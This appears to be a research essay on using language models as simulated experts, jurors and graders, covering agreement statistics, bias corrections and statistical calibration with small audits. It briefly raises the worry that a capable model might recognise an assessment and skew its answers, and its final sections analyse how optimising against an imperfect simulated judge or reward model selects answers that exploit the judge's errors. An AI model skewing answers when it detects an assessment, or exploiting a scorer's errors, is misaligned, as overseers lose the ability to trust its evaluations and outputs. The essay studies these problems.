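Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat three studies that had used real ones. In the first, two groups of cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with an AI system's help. The specialists started from a 25% chance without AI and made an estimate for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming that task was the hardest the AI could solve. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. The panel simulated by GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5 points, and the one simulated by Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8.

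GPT-5.1 was closer to one group of experts than the two groups were to each other. But if the groups are 16.6 points apart, a simulated panel within 5 points of one must be at least 11.6 points from the other. Whether the simulator looks excellent or mediocre therefore depends on which group is the standard.

The models' estimates differed most from the specialists' on a task called "Unbreakable", where the models put the chance of success at 51% to 61% and the specialists put it at 30% to 39%. The specialists had noticed that the fastest human team took a long time on this task even though it wasn't especially difficult. The models may have treated the solving time as a measure of difficulty.

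The second study is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. They estimated ten quantities for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, such as the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage done. Each expert gave 50 estimates, covering five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons, then repeated the exercise after a discussion. Murray and colleagues also ran a simulated panel, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, and Lorenz and Fritz later put the same questions to their own panels. The two comparisons are not independent, since both use the same nine experts and Fritz worked on both.

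Both comparisons found close agreement on probabilities. Murray and colleagues report that their simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Agreement was worse for quantities without an upper limit, where their simulated panel gave figures up to 70% lower than the experts did. Lorenz and Fritz also found large gaps for these quantities, but their simulated estimates were not always the lower ones. The table gives the median final estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest task.

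| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Murray and colleagues suggested, based on their own results, that simulated experts resemble the more conservative human experts. But the Opus panel's estimate of the number of attackers was nearly six times the human median, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model. An assessor therefore couldn't correct the error by raising every simulated figure by the same amount.

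Reading the panellists' rationales wouldn't have exposed the problem either. On these two questions, both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles to growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market. Yet GPT-5.1's panel estimated that the number of attackers could grow about 2.7 times, while Opus's estimated about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 human and simulated rationales for 11 patterns of reasoning. Adding these labels to the panel and the question explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

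The third study compared two simulated panels with 22 specialists in climate science. The specialists' estimates of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels were published in 2019. For 2050 under strong warming, their median was 120 millimetres above the baseline, while both simulated panels gave about 65. The models may have been trained on the 2019 study, but if so, their estimates still differed from it.

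Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 measurements of the ice sheets made since the original study, and its medians fell by between 11% and 28%. Its median for 2300 under strong warming, already about half the specialists' figure, fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A panel of scientists could not update its estimates with so little effort. But nobody asked the scientists to revise theirs using the same measurements, so the experiment shows only that the simulated panel responds to new evidence, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the response was the right size.

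### When the experts and the models answered different questions

One gap between the simulated and human experts in the ransomware study came from how they read a question, not from their beliefs about crime. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. In each simulated panel, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as if the question covered only victims who pay, which was the intended meaning.

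The models' reading was defensible given the wording. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question to make clear that the amount was conditional on payment, every simulated panellist began within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel then stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI capability, but Opus's still rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

Discussion had made the original error worse. One member of the Opus panel had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported an average of $254,000 and said one expert was notably higher, the panellist decided it was an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. A human panel can also talk a correct minority out of its view, but its members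 don't all start with the habits of a single model.

The Opus panellists' written rationales mentioned "modest increases" but not the multiplication. Lorenz and Fritz found the $165,000 starting point only by reading the reasoning the model produced before its answer. The estimates themselves were a warning sign, though, because they implied that criminals with a capable AI would collect less than they do without one, which would be odd.

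Restating the ambiguous question corrected a flaw in the study, but the agreement that followed is weak evidence that simulated experts match real ones, because Lorenz and Fritz already knew the human answers when they changed the wording. They had a good reason for the change and weren't trying to get a particular result, but a new test would need its questions settled before anyone had compared the panels. In a study with no human panel, an ambiguity that produced a plausible number might never be noticed.

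### From single estimates to total risk

Risk assessors rarely use one of these estimates alone. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack to get the expected annual loss, so errors in the same direction compound. If a simulated panel matches the experts on the chance of success but its estimates of the other three quantities are half as large, its total will be one eighth of theirs. In the actual comparison, the rise in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the rise that the simulated experts expected.

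Part of this gap disappears if one compares medians, as Lorenz and Fritz mostly did. In the first round, the human experts' average for the number of attackers with the most capable AI was 52, while the median of their final answers was 30. GPT-5.1's figure was 27 both times, which is close to the median but only about half the average. Some experts may have lowered their estimates between rounds, but a few very high estimates would also pull the average far above the median. Such estimates matter because expected loss depends on the average.

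The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study also gave inconsistent estimates, which the human panel as a whole did not. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve an easier task, even though the question stipulated that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues offer several explanations, including that their ranking of the tasks was wrong and the models' departures from it were correct. The human experts had also seen all the tasks together, which makes it easier to give consistent answers. Lorenz and Fritz let each simulated panellist refer back to its earlier answers, and in the malware study the estimates rose steadily with difficulty. They used different models from Murray and colleagues, so this only hints that showing a simulator its earlier answers is enough to fix the problem.

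The experts' estimates were an imperfect standard for judging a simulator. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. A simulator could match the experts less closely because it avoided such mistakes, but without the true figures, no one can tell whether a difference from an expert's estimate is a correction or an error.

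Murray and colleagues still used simulated experts because they had nine attack scenarios to model and the resources for a human panel on only one. The simulated experts estimated AI's effects in the other eight, and a single cybersecurity expert reviewed the estimates for implausible values. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray also co-wrote, reports similar caution from a workshop of 22 specialists several months after that study. Some participants objected that simulated experts are new and lack empirical validation. There was also strong interest in testing them, because so few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues add that human groups disagree so much on these questions that even the human baseline is uncertain.

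Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because a language model that estimates how dangerous language models are is judging systems built like itself. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in an assessment and skew its answers. The models' estimates so far are not consistently higher or lower than those of the human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated less harm than the experts did, while Claude Opus 4.1 estimated more attackers and more attacks. Their remaining concern is that policymakers may refuse to accept even a perfectly accurate simulated estimate, because human experts have an institutional standing that a model lacks.

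### Predicting one person at a time

When a panel estimates a single quantity, its members' errors can cancel out. But the simulator on the night ward has to predict one pharmacist's decision about one patient. A study of mock jurors, who are not experts, shows how different these two tasks are.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026), about 1,200 American adults read a short account of a robbery trial with two defendants. One defendant had confessed to the police, and the versions of the confession differed in how directly they implicated the other man, from using his name to leaving a blank. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made a guilty verdict against the second man. The researchers then gave three language models each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education and asked for that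 person's rating.

The researchers first let the models invent their own jurors. One was a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and another was the main character of the television comedy *The Office*, which gave the paper its title. The results below are for jurors based on real profiles.

| Source of the rating | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
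| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

GPT-4.1's ratings were almost exactly right on average, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. For a given juror, it was still off by a quarter of the scale. A lawyer could have learned something from the ratings about how damaging a confession would seem to the public, but very little about whether to accept a particular juror.

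Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with the real jurors' average distance from their group's mean, which was 2.03, and conclude that even the best model was less consistent than real people. You would also get an average error of 2.03 by ignoring the profiles and predicting the group mean for every juror, so even with five facts about each juror, GPT-4.1 did worse than that constant guess. But you would need to survey real jurors to know the mean. If you instead used one randomly chosen juror's rating to predict another's, and the ratings followed a bell curve, you would miss by about 2.9 on average (2.03 multiplied by the square root of 2). By that standard, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a real juror would, Gemini did about the same, and Claude did worse.

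The choice of standard matters just as much when developers compare a model with experts. Suppose 80% of pharmacists would approve a certain dose. Two pharmacists picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a simulator that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random pharmacist 80% of the time. A simulator can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another just by learning the most common answer, without being a better judge than any of them. To find out whether it could replace a particular colleague, developers should look at the cases where that colleague disagrees with the majority.

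To improve on their results, Harrington and Stillwell trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the survey responses. Its answers moved much closer to the human ones, and on several questions were statistically consistent with the distribution of real ratings. This suggests that a simulator can learn things from real verdicts that it doesn't get from a persona prompt. The evidence is early, though, because the researchers had not set aside a separate group of jurors to test the trained model on. They also trained it on the average or most common answer to each question, so it had little chance to learn how individuals differ. Whether the gain would carry over to a different crime or kind of evidence is unknown.

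### Model graders and the experts they replace

Developers who use language models to grade answers usually report how often the model agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that strong models agree with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. It adds that agreement varies with the task and with the expertise of the people comparing the answers, so the figure may not hold in medicine or law.

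A percentage of this kind can also flatter a grader. The pharmacist approved 10,500 of her 12,000 past recommendations, so a simulator that approved everything would have matched her on 87.5% of them. Statisticians often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their usual rate of approval, c:

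κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For the simulator that approves everything, observed agreement (p) and chance agreement (c) are both 0.875, so kappa is zero. Another simulator might match the real expert on 92% of decisions while approving as often as she does. Its chance agreement would be 0.78 (0.875² + 0.125²), and its kappa would be about 0.63. The two simulators' observed agreement differs by only 4.5 percentage points, but the first would never stop a dangerous dose.

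Even a corrected score needs a baseline, usually how often experts agree with each other. OpenAI's automated grader for professional work agreed with experts five percentage points less often than that. An absolute target such as 90% would make little sense on tasks where two experienced professionals often prefer different pieces of work.

DeShong and colleagues propose the same standard but had no experts to apply it with. They were building an AI coach for students of dental hygiene and needed a model to grade its feedback. Experts were too slow and costly, so the team first compared three candidate graders that could run on local computers with two commercial ones. On six of seven measures, two of the local graders resembled the commercial graders about as closely as the commercial graders resembled each other. This screening can find graders that are broken or unusual, which leaves fewer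 for experts to check, but it can't show that any grader is right. One commercial grader reported invented information in the coach's answers that none of the other four reported. That report may have been false, or the other four may have missed a real fault. DeShong and colleagues leave for later the final stage, in which experts grade the answers without seeing the models' scores.

Agreement between a model and real experts can mislead if they reach their verdicts in different ways. One group of researchers compared six language models' ratings of the reliability of news websites with those of two specialist services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and members of the public. The models and the public followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying a rating. The models' ratings agreed with the human ones, but their criteria consistently differed.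 The researchers suspect that the models rely on associations between words and tend to treat a reliable style as if it were reliable content. One of them wrote in Scientific American that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers observed which criteria the models chose and how they justified their ratings, but these may not reveal how a model arrived at its answer, as the silent multiplication in the ransom study showed. The members of the public weren't experts either. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about high agreement on well-known cases. Judging a familiar news site by style and reputation usually leads to the same rating as checking it carefully, but this may not hold for a new site that copies the look of a respectable newspaper.

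### Unfamiliar cases and missing disagreement

Simulated panels also seem less reliable on questions further from what is already known. In the CyberGym test, the panel's estimates were least accurate for agents that had outperformed every agent it was shown. In the ransomware study, simulated panels gave estimates close to the experts' for AI systems with modest abilities, but the estimates diverged as the hypothetical AI became more capable. For sea levels in 2300 under strong warming, the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Human experts also disagree most about such questions, so the problem is partly that the questions are hard. But assessors most want help with these questions, because they often have data for the familiar ones.

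A good expert would admit to being less sure about an unfamiliar topic, but the simulated panellists did so only partly. In the benchmark tests, their plausible ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

Disagreement within a simulated panel is not a dependable warning either. In the ransomware study, panellists with different personas but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while panellists with the same persona but different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study with five identical "superforecasters" in place of the specialists, the estimates moved by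 only two or three points. Most of the variety comes from the choice of model. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between different models, since the near-consensus at the end reflects the discussion more than the evidence.

Murray and colleagues found the same lack of spread, and it affected their risk totals. The human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable for systems that nobody has yet seen. The simulated experts did not. In two scenarios that relied on simulated experts alone, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, estimated total risk fell when the attackers gained access to current AI. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might get in the attackers' way. But they had also replaced the lopsided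 ranges in the baseline, which allowed for rare and very large losses, with narrower and more symmetrical ones, and this alone lowers the expected loss. In the scenario with a human panel, the experts gave very large losses enough weight to raise their average above the middle half of their own distribution.

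## Can a small sample of real verdicts vouch for the rest?

Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with real ones on one attack scenario, then relied on simulated experts for eight others. Anyone who uses a simulator has to take a similar step, from cases an expert has judged to cases no expert will judge. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify this step. The paper is about language models that stand in for participants in behavioural experiments, but the statistics are the same for experts.

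Researchers can use a small sample of real verdicts in two ways. They can show that the simulator agrees with people on those cases, then treat the two as interchangeable on related ones. Or they can use *statistical calibration*, which measures how far off the simulator's average is and corrects it. Hullman and colleagues think the first approach is useful for exploring ideas but can't confirm a finding, because agreement on one set of cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the next.

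### Why agreement isn't enough

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with three language models, collecting one response for each original participant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, reproducing 81% of the main effects (differences due to a single factor) that the original studies had found. But where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4 still produced one in 68% of cases, Claude in 80% and DeepSeek V3 in 83%.

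Some of the extra effects may be real. Cui and colleagues point out that people get tired and distracted, so a study of people can miss a small effect. GPT-4's answers also varied less than people's, but that explains only part of the extra effects, because the differences between its group averages were about two and a half times as large.

A positive result from the model is only weak evidence that an effect would hold up in people, and the replication rate alone doesn't show this. Cui and colleagues' totals imply that GPT-4 found a significant effect in about 85% of the cases where people had shown one, compared with 68% where they had not. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, ten of which would hold up in people. At those rates, GPT-4 would support eight or nine of the ten and 61 of the other 90. The researcher could drop the other 30 or so, but among the hypotheses that remained,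 the share that would hold up would rise only from 10% to 12%.

A simulator can also get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used ratings from 522 people who had judged the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label. They gave three models the same headlines and a short description of each participant. The label significantly affected the ratings of all three models, as it did people's. By a standard measure of effect size, it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in a small Llama model's.

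High agreement on individual verdicts doesn't rule out such errors, because even a few mistakes can distort a comparison if they favor one group over the other. Suppose the pharmacist would pass 70% of an AI's answers about patients with kidney disease and 90% of its answers about other patients. A simulator that wrongly passes 10% of the answers about kidney patients and wrongly fails 10% of the others would match her 90% of the time in both groups. But it would pass 80% of the answers in each group, so the hospital would conclude that kidney disease made no difference. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024), which Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

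*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case. A judge that agrees with experts at a rate of r can still give a system an average score that is off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Its errors may favour one system and penalise another, so at 95% agreement it could put two systems in the wrong order even if experts scored them almost ten percentage points apart. Leading systems often differ by only two or three percentage points.

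Better systems can even get lower scores. GPT-4 answers 84% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to the exam and simulated a series of better models by correcting more and more of the wrong ones. Using GPT-4's answers as the key reversed the models' ranking. This can happen when two models share many wrong answers, because correcting a shared wrong answer turns a match with the key into a mismatch.

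### Correcting the average

Suppose the hospital's AI has answered 10,000 questions from nurses, and the hospital wants to know what share of the answers the pharmacist would pass. Her simulator passes 80% of them. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, her pass rate must equal the simulator's pass rate plus the average difference between her verdicts and the simulator's. The hospital can't observe that difference for all 10,000 answers, but it can estimate it by asking her to judge a random sample:

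corrected rate = simulated pass rate + average of (real − simulated) on the audited answers

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. Say the pharmacist audits 200 answers, with these results:

| | She passes | She fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator passes | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Simulator fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

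The simulator wrongly passed 11% of the audited answers and wrongly failed 2%, so its 80% pass rate is nine points too high. The corrected rate is 71%.

The nine-point gap comes from only 200 answers, so it is uncertain. With N simulated verdicts and n real ones, the variance of the corrected rate is

Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − simulated) / n

The first term is 0.16/10,000, which is negligible. In the second, the two verdicts differ on 13% of answers and by nine points on average, so the variance of the difference is 0.13 − 0.09², or 0.122, which is then divided by 200. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 2.5 percentage points. The pharmacist's 200 verdicts alone would also have given 71%, but with a standard error of 3.2 points. She would have had to judge about 330 answers to reach 2.5 points without the simulator.

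The extra precision comes from knowing how typical the audited answers were. If the simulator had passed 84% of the 200 audited answers but still 80% of all 10,000, the sample would probably have been easier than average, so the formula would lower the pharmacist's own pass rate by four points. If the simulator were a poor predictor of her verdicts, a full adjustment would add more noise than it removed. Statisticians therefore multiply the adjustment by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best factor is about 0.75, which reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, as if she had judged 360 answers. With the right factor, the result is never less precise than the real verdicts alone.

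The calculation is valid only if the hospital picks the audited answers at random. If the pharmacist read only the answers that looked doubtful, the gap would probably be larger than usual. The hospital may audit some kinds of answer more often than others, as long as it knows the probability of choosing each one and weights the results to match. It also mustn't train the simulator on the audited verdicts, since the gap could then vanish on those 200 answers and remain on the rest. The 71% estimates the share of answers the pharmacist would pass, including any bad ones she would pass by mistake.

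### Separating the two kinds of error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the simulator's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers that it fails. Taking the pharmacist's verdicts as the standard, the sensitivity is 138/142, or 97%, and the specificity is 36/58, or 62%. The corrected rate is

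(simulated pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is 0.421/0.593, or 71% again. But the standard error is now 3.6 points, worse than if the hospital had ignored the simulator. Dividing by 0.593 magnifies every error in the top line, and the formula makes no use of the fact that the pharmacist passed 71% of a random sample. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be noisier than the alternatives. They reduce the noise by collecting a few real verdicts of each kind, then using the results to decide whether to collect more verdicts on good answers or on bad ones.

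The 0.593 also means that a simulator can understate progress. If the AI's true pass rate rose by ten percentage points and the error rates stayed the same, the simulated rate would rise by only about six.

Lee and colleagues prefer this correction because it can still work when the audited answers differ from the new ones. Suppose the hospital installs another AI, and the pharmacist would pass only half of its answers. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the simulator would pass about 68% of them. Subtracting the old nine-point gap would give 59%, but the sensitivity-specificity formula gives the correct 50%. However, the formula works only if the two error rates stay the same. If the new AI's bad answers were more polished and the simulator caught 45% of them instead of 62%, the formula would give 64% instead of 50%.

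With few real verdicts, the estimated error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the audit to work out a plausible range for each rate, then estimates both rates within those ranges, together with the system's failure rate. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30%. The gains were largest when there were fewest real verdicts.

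### How many real verdicts a simulator can save

Extra simulated verdicts soon add little. Even with an unlimited number of them, the hospital's n real verdicts would be worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) real verdicts alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.67, so the 200 real verdicts could be worth at most about 365. With 10,000 simulated verdicts, they are already worth 360.

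Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of real verdicts needed by more than half. Suppose a system gives ten bad answers in every 100, and the judge also makes ten mistakes in grading them. If the judge catches all ten bad answers, its ten mistakes must all be good answers it failed. If it catches only six, it has passed four bad answers and failed six good ones. Either way, half of its rejections are wrong. Even the judge that catches all ten has a squared correlation of 0.44 with the truth, so adding its verdicts would make 200 real verdicts worth at most 360, a factor of 1.8. This factor gets closer to two as the system improves, but never exceeds it.

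This limit matters most for new systems that may be better than any available judge, which are also the ones developers most need to evaluate. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit doesn't apply to the pharmacist's simulator, because it matches her on 87% of answers while the AI gets 71% right by her standard. Even so, the simulator saves slightly less than half.

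Savings in practice have often been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues (2025), who combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) gained up to 14% on two social surveys. Both teams were predicting ordinary people's survey answers, which can change from one day to the next. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains on tasks such as labelling text, where people disagree less.

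Whether a saving justifies the trouble depends on what a verdict costs. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labels. At that rate and ten minutes a verdict, the 130 verdicts saved in the first calculation would cost almost $11,000.

Unell and colleagues reduce the number of expert scores needed to estimate how closely a judge's scores track those of experts across a collection of texts. Their program draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. Experts then score only that subset. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer expert scores than random selection for the same accuracy. It gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate because, in a small sample, such an estimate can be too noisy to be useful. It also assumes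 that a subset that is typical of how models disagree with each other is typical of how they disagree with experts. That assumption may fail when the models miss the same things, as they often seem to.

### Telling bias from quality

Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without any real verdicts. Language models often favour longer or more elaborate answers, for example, so a developer might add a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate its size from the judge's own choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work. The model they consider is

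score = quality + c × elaboration

where elaboration is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the judge's bias. Suppose the judge's choices imply that an elaborate answer scores 1.5 more than a plain one. The elaborate answer may be better by 1.5, with no bias. It may be equally good, with a bias of 1.5, or worse by 0.5, with a bias of 2. All three versions predict exactly the same choices. The same trade between quality and bias works for every elaborate answer at once, so more comparisons don't help. In 48 sets of judgements from real models, the data fitted every value of c equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

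The software still produces an estimate because the developer has to supply a starting assumption, usually that elaborate answers are on average no better or worse than plain ones. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps when this is roughly true, but does harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passes a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. In medicine the assumption could easily be false, since a longer answer may be better because it includes relevant details, such as the state of the patient's kidneys.

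A developer can get the missing information by giving the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same answer. Because the content is identical, any preference must come from the presentation. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on such pairs, it chose the elaborate version every time. But this method treats the extra words as worthless, which was true in the experiment because the researchers wrote them to add nothing. If the pharmacist values an explanation of the dose, the developer can learn how much only from her own verdicts.

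The other solution is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, no harmful correction passed this check when it used at least ten verdicts, though they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 6%. The bias varies a good deal between judges, so the developer needs to repeat the check for each one. Correcting for the bias helped five cheap models find more of the best answers but made no difference to the leading models.

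### When the new cases are different

A random audit supports conclusions only about the collection it was drawn from. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), from the music-streaming company Spotify, examines what happens when a company wants to apply a correction from past experiments to a new one. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini predict how often people would click on each news headline in thousands of past tests. The predicted effects were 39% as large as the real ones, but in Cui and colleagues' experiments the models' effects were two to three times too large. There is therefore no standard factor for adjusting a simulator.

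The researchers then used some of the past tests to learn how predictions relate to clicks, and checked the result on the others. A straight-line correction missed the real effect by 3.8 standard errors. Two machine-learning methods, both more flexible, came close enough that chance could explain the remaining gap.

A company that relies on such a correction in a new experiment has to assume that the prediction captures everything about the change that affects how users respond, and that predictions relate to behaviour in the same way as they did in the past. Spotify points out that past data can cast doubt on these assumptions but can't prove them for something the company has never tried. Headlines were close to an ideal case, since the tests were all alike and language models were trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. The assumptions would be harder to defend for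 a new price or page layout.

The hospital would have the same difficulty if it began using a drug that appears in none of the 200 audited answers. To apply the nine-point gap to answers about that drug, it would have to assume that they resemble the audited ones. A correction can also go out of date even if the questions stay the same, because the company that supplies the simulator's model may update or replace it.

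Fresh audits deal with these changes while the expert is available, and random checks during a system's training or use would keep the sample current. But access to experts doesn't last. *EuroExec*, the test of executive decision-making, notes that adding newer models gets harder as the team loses access to the people who did the original grading. New evaluators would produce different numbers, so the team might have to repeat the whole study.

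### Single verdicts and absent experts

A corrected average can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The simulator passed 8,000 of the nurses' 10,000 answers. In the audit, 22 of its 160 passes were wrong, so about 1,100 of the 8,000 probably are too. By the same reasoning, about 200 of the 2,000 answers it failed were good. Taking 1,100 from 8,000 and adding 200 gives 7,100, the corrected 71%. The hospital can use the correction to estimate how many answers the simulator misjudged, but not to identify them.

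A nurse who reads an answer the simulator passed can infer that the pharmacist would pass about 86% of such answers, averaged over all topics. If the question concerns kidney failure, the nurse needs the error rate for kidney failure questions, but perhaps only six of the 200 audited answers were about them. Even if the simulator had judged all six correctly, its error rate on such questions could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The audit is also too small to rule out rare, dangerous errors. If it had found no dangerous answer that the simulator had passed, there could still be about 150 among the 10,000.

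When no expert can be asked, no formula can supply the average difference between real and simulated verdicts. If the pharmacist had died, the hospital could have kept some of her 12,000 old decisions out of the simulator's training and compared them with the simulator's verdicts on the same cases. This would measure the gap for the kinds of cases she used to see, but the hospital would have to assume that the gap was the same for later ones. For the idealised pharmacist, or the drug combination that no human understands, the hospital would have no old verdicts to compare.

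## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy the simulation?

The hospital could use the pharmacist's 200 real verdicts to work out how often her simulator was wrong about the AI's ordinary answers. That error rate is no longer reliable once the hospital uses the simulator to choose the answers. The AI may write many candidates and send the nurse only the one with the highest simulated score, or training may make high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, the answers that reach the ward are selected for high simulated scores, so they include a disproportionate share of those the simulator scored highly by mistake.

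Suppose 1% of the AI's candidate answers are bad but the simulator rates them above every good answer, and it judges the rest exactly as the pharmacist would. Its fidelity is then 99%. If a set of candidates contains any of these bad answers, the simulator will pick one. With n candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. But a random audit of 200 answers would contain only two of these bad answers on average, so the hospital would see about 99% agreement with the pharmacist.

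An equal error in every score shifts the average but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the effect of errors on a choice depends on whether they fall on the outputs that selection favours.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful score can go bad. A system gives one of three answers. Two are common, each with a probability of 49%, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the simulator overrates. The simulated scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the system's ordinary output, scores and quality have a correlation of 0.88, which would look excellent in a test. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates gives these averages:

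| Candidates | Simulated score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few candidates helps, because the simulator correctly scores the best answer above the middling one. With 20 candidates the benefit is gone, and with 100 the system gives the worst answer most of the time. The simulated score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

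*Optimizing the Score* cites an analysis in which true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the errors are.

### An experiment with a model as the true judge

*Goodhart's law* is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen this happen with preference models, but measuring the effect takes a great many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a preference model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against each imitation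 and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks one. In reinforcement learning, the imitation's score is the reward. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept climbing. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

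Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original language model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the losses build up. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

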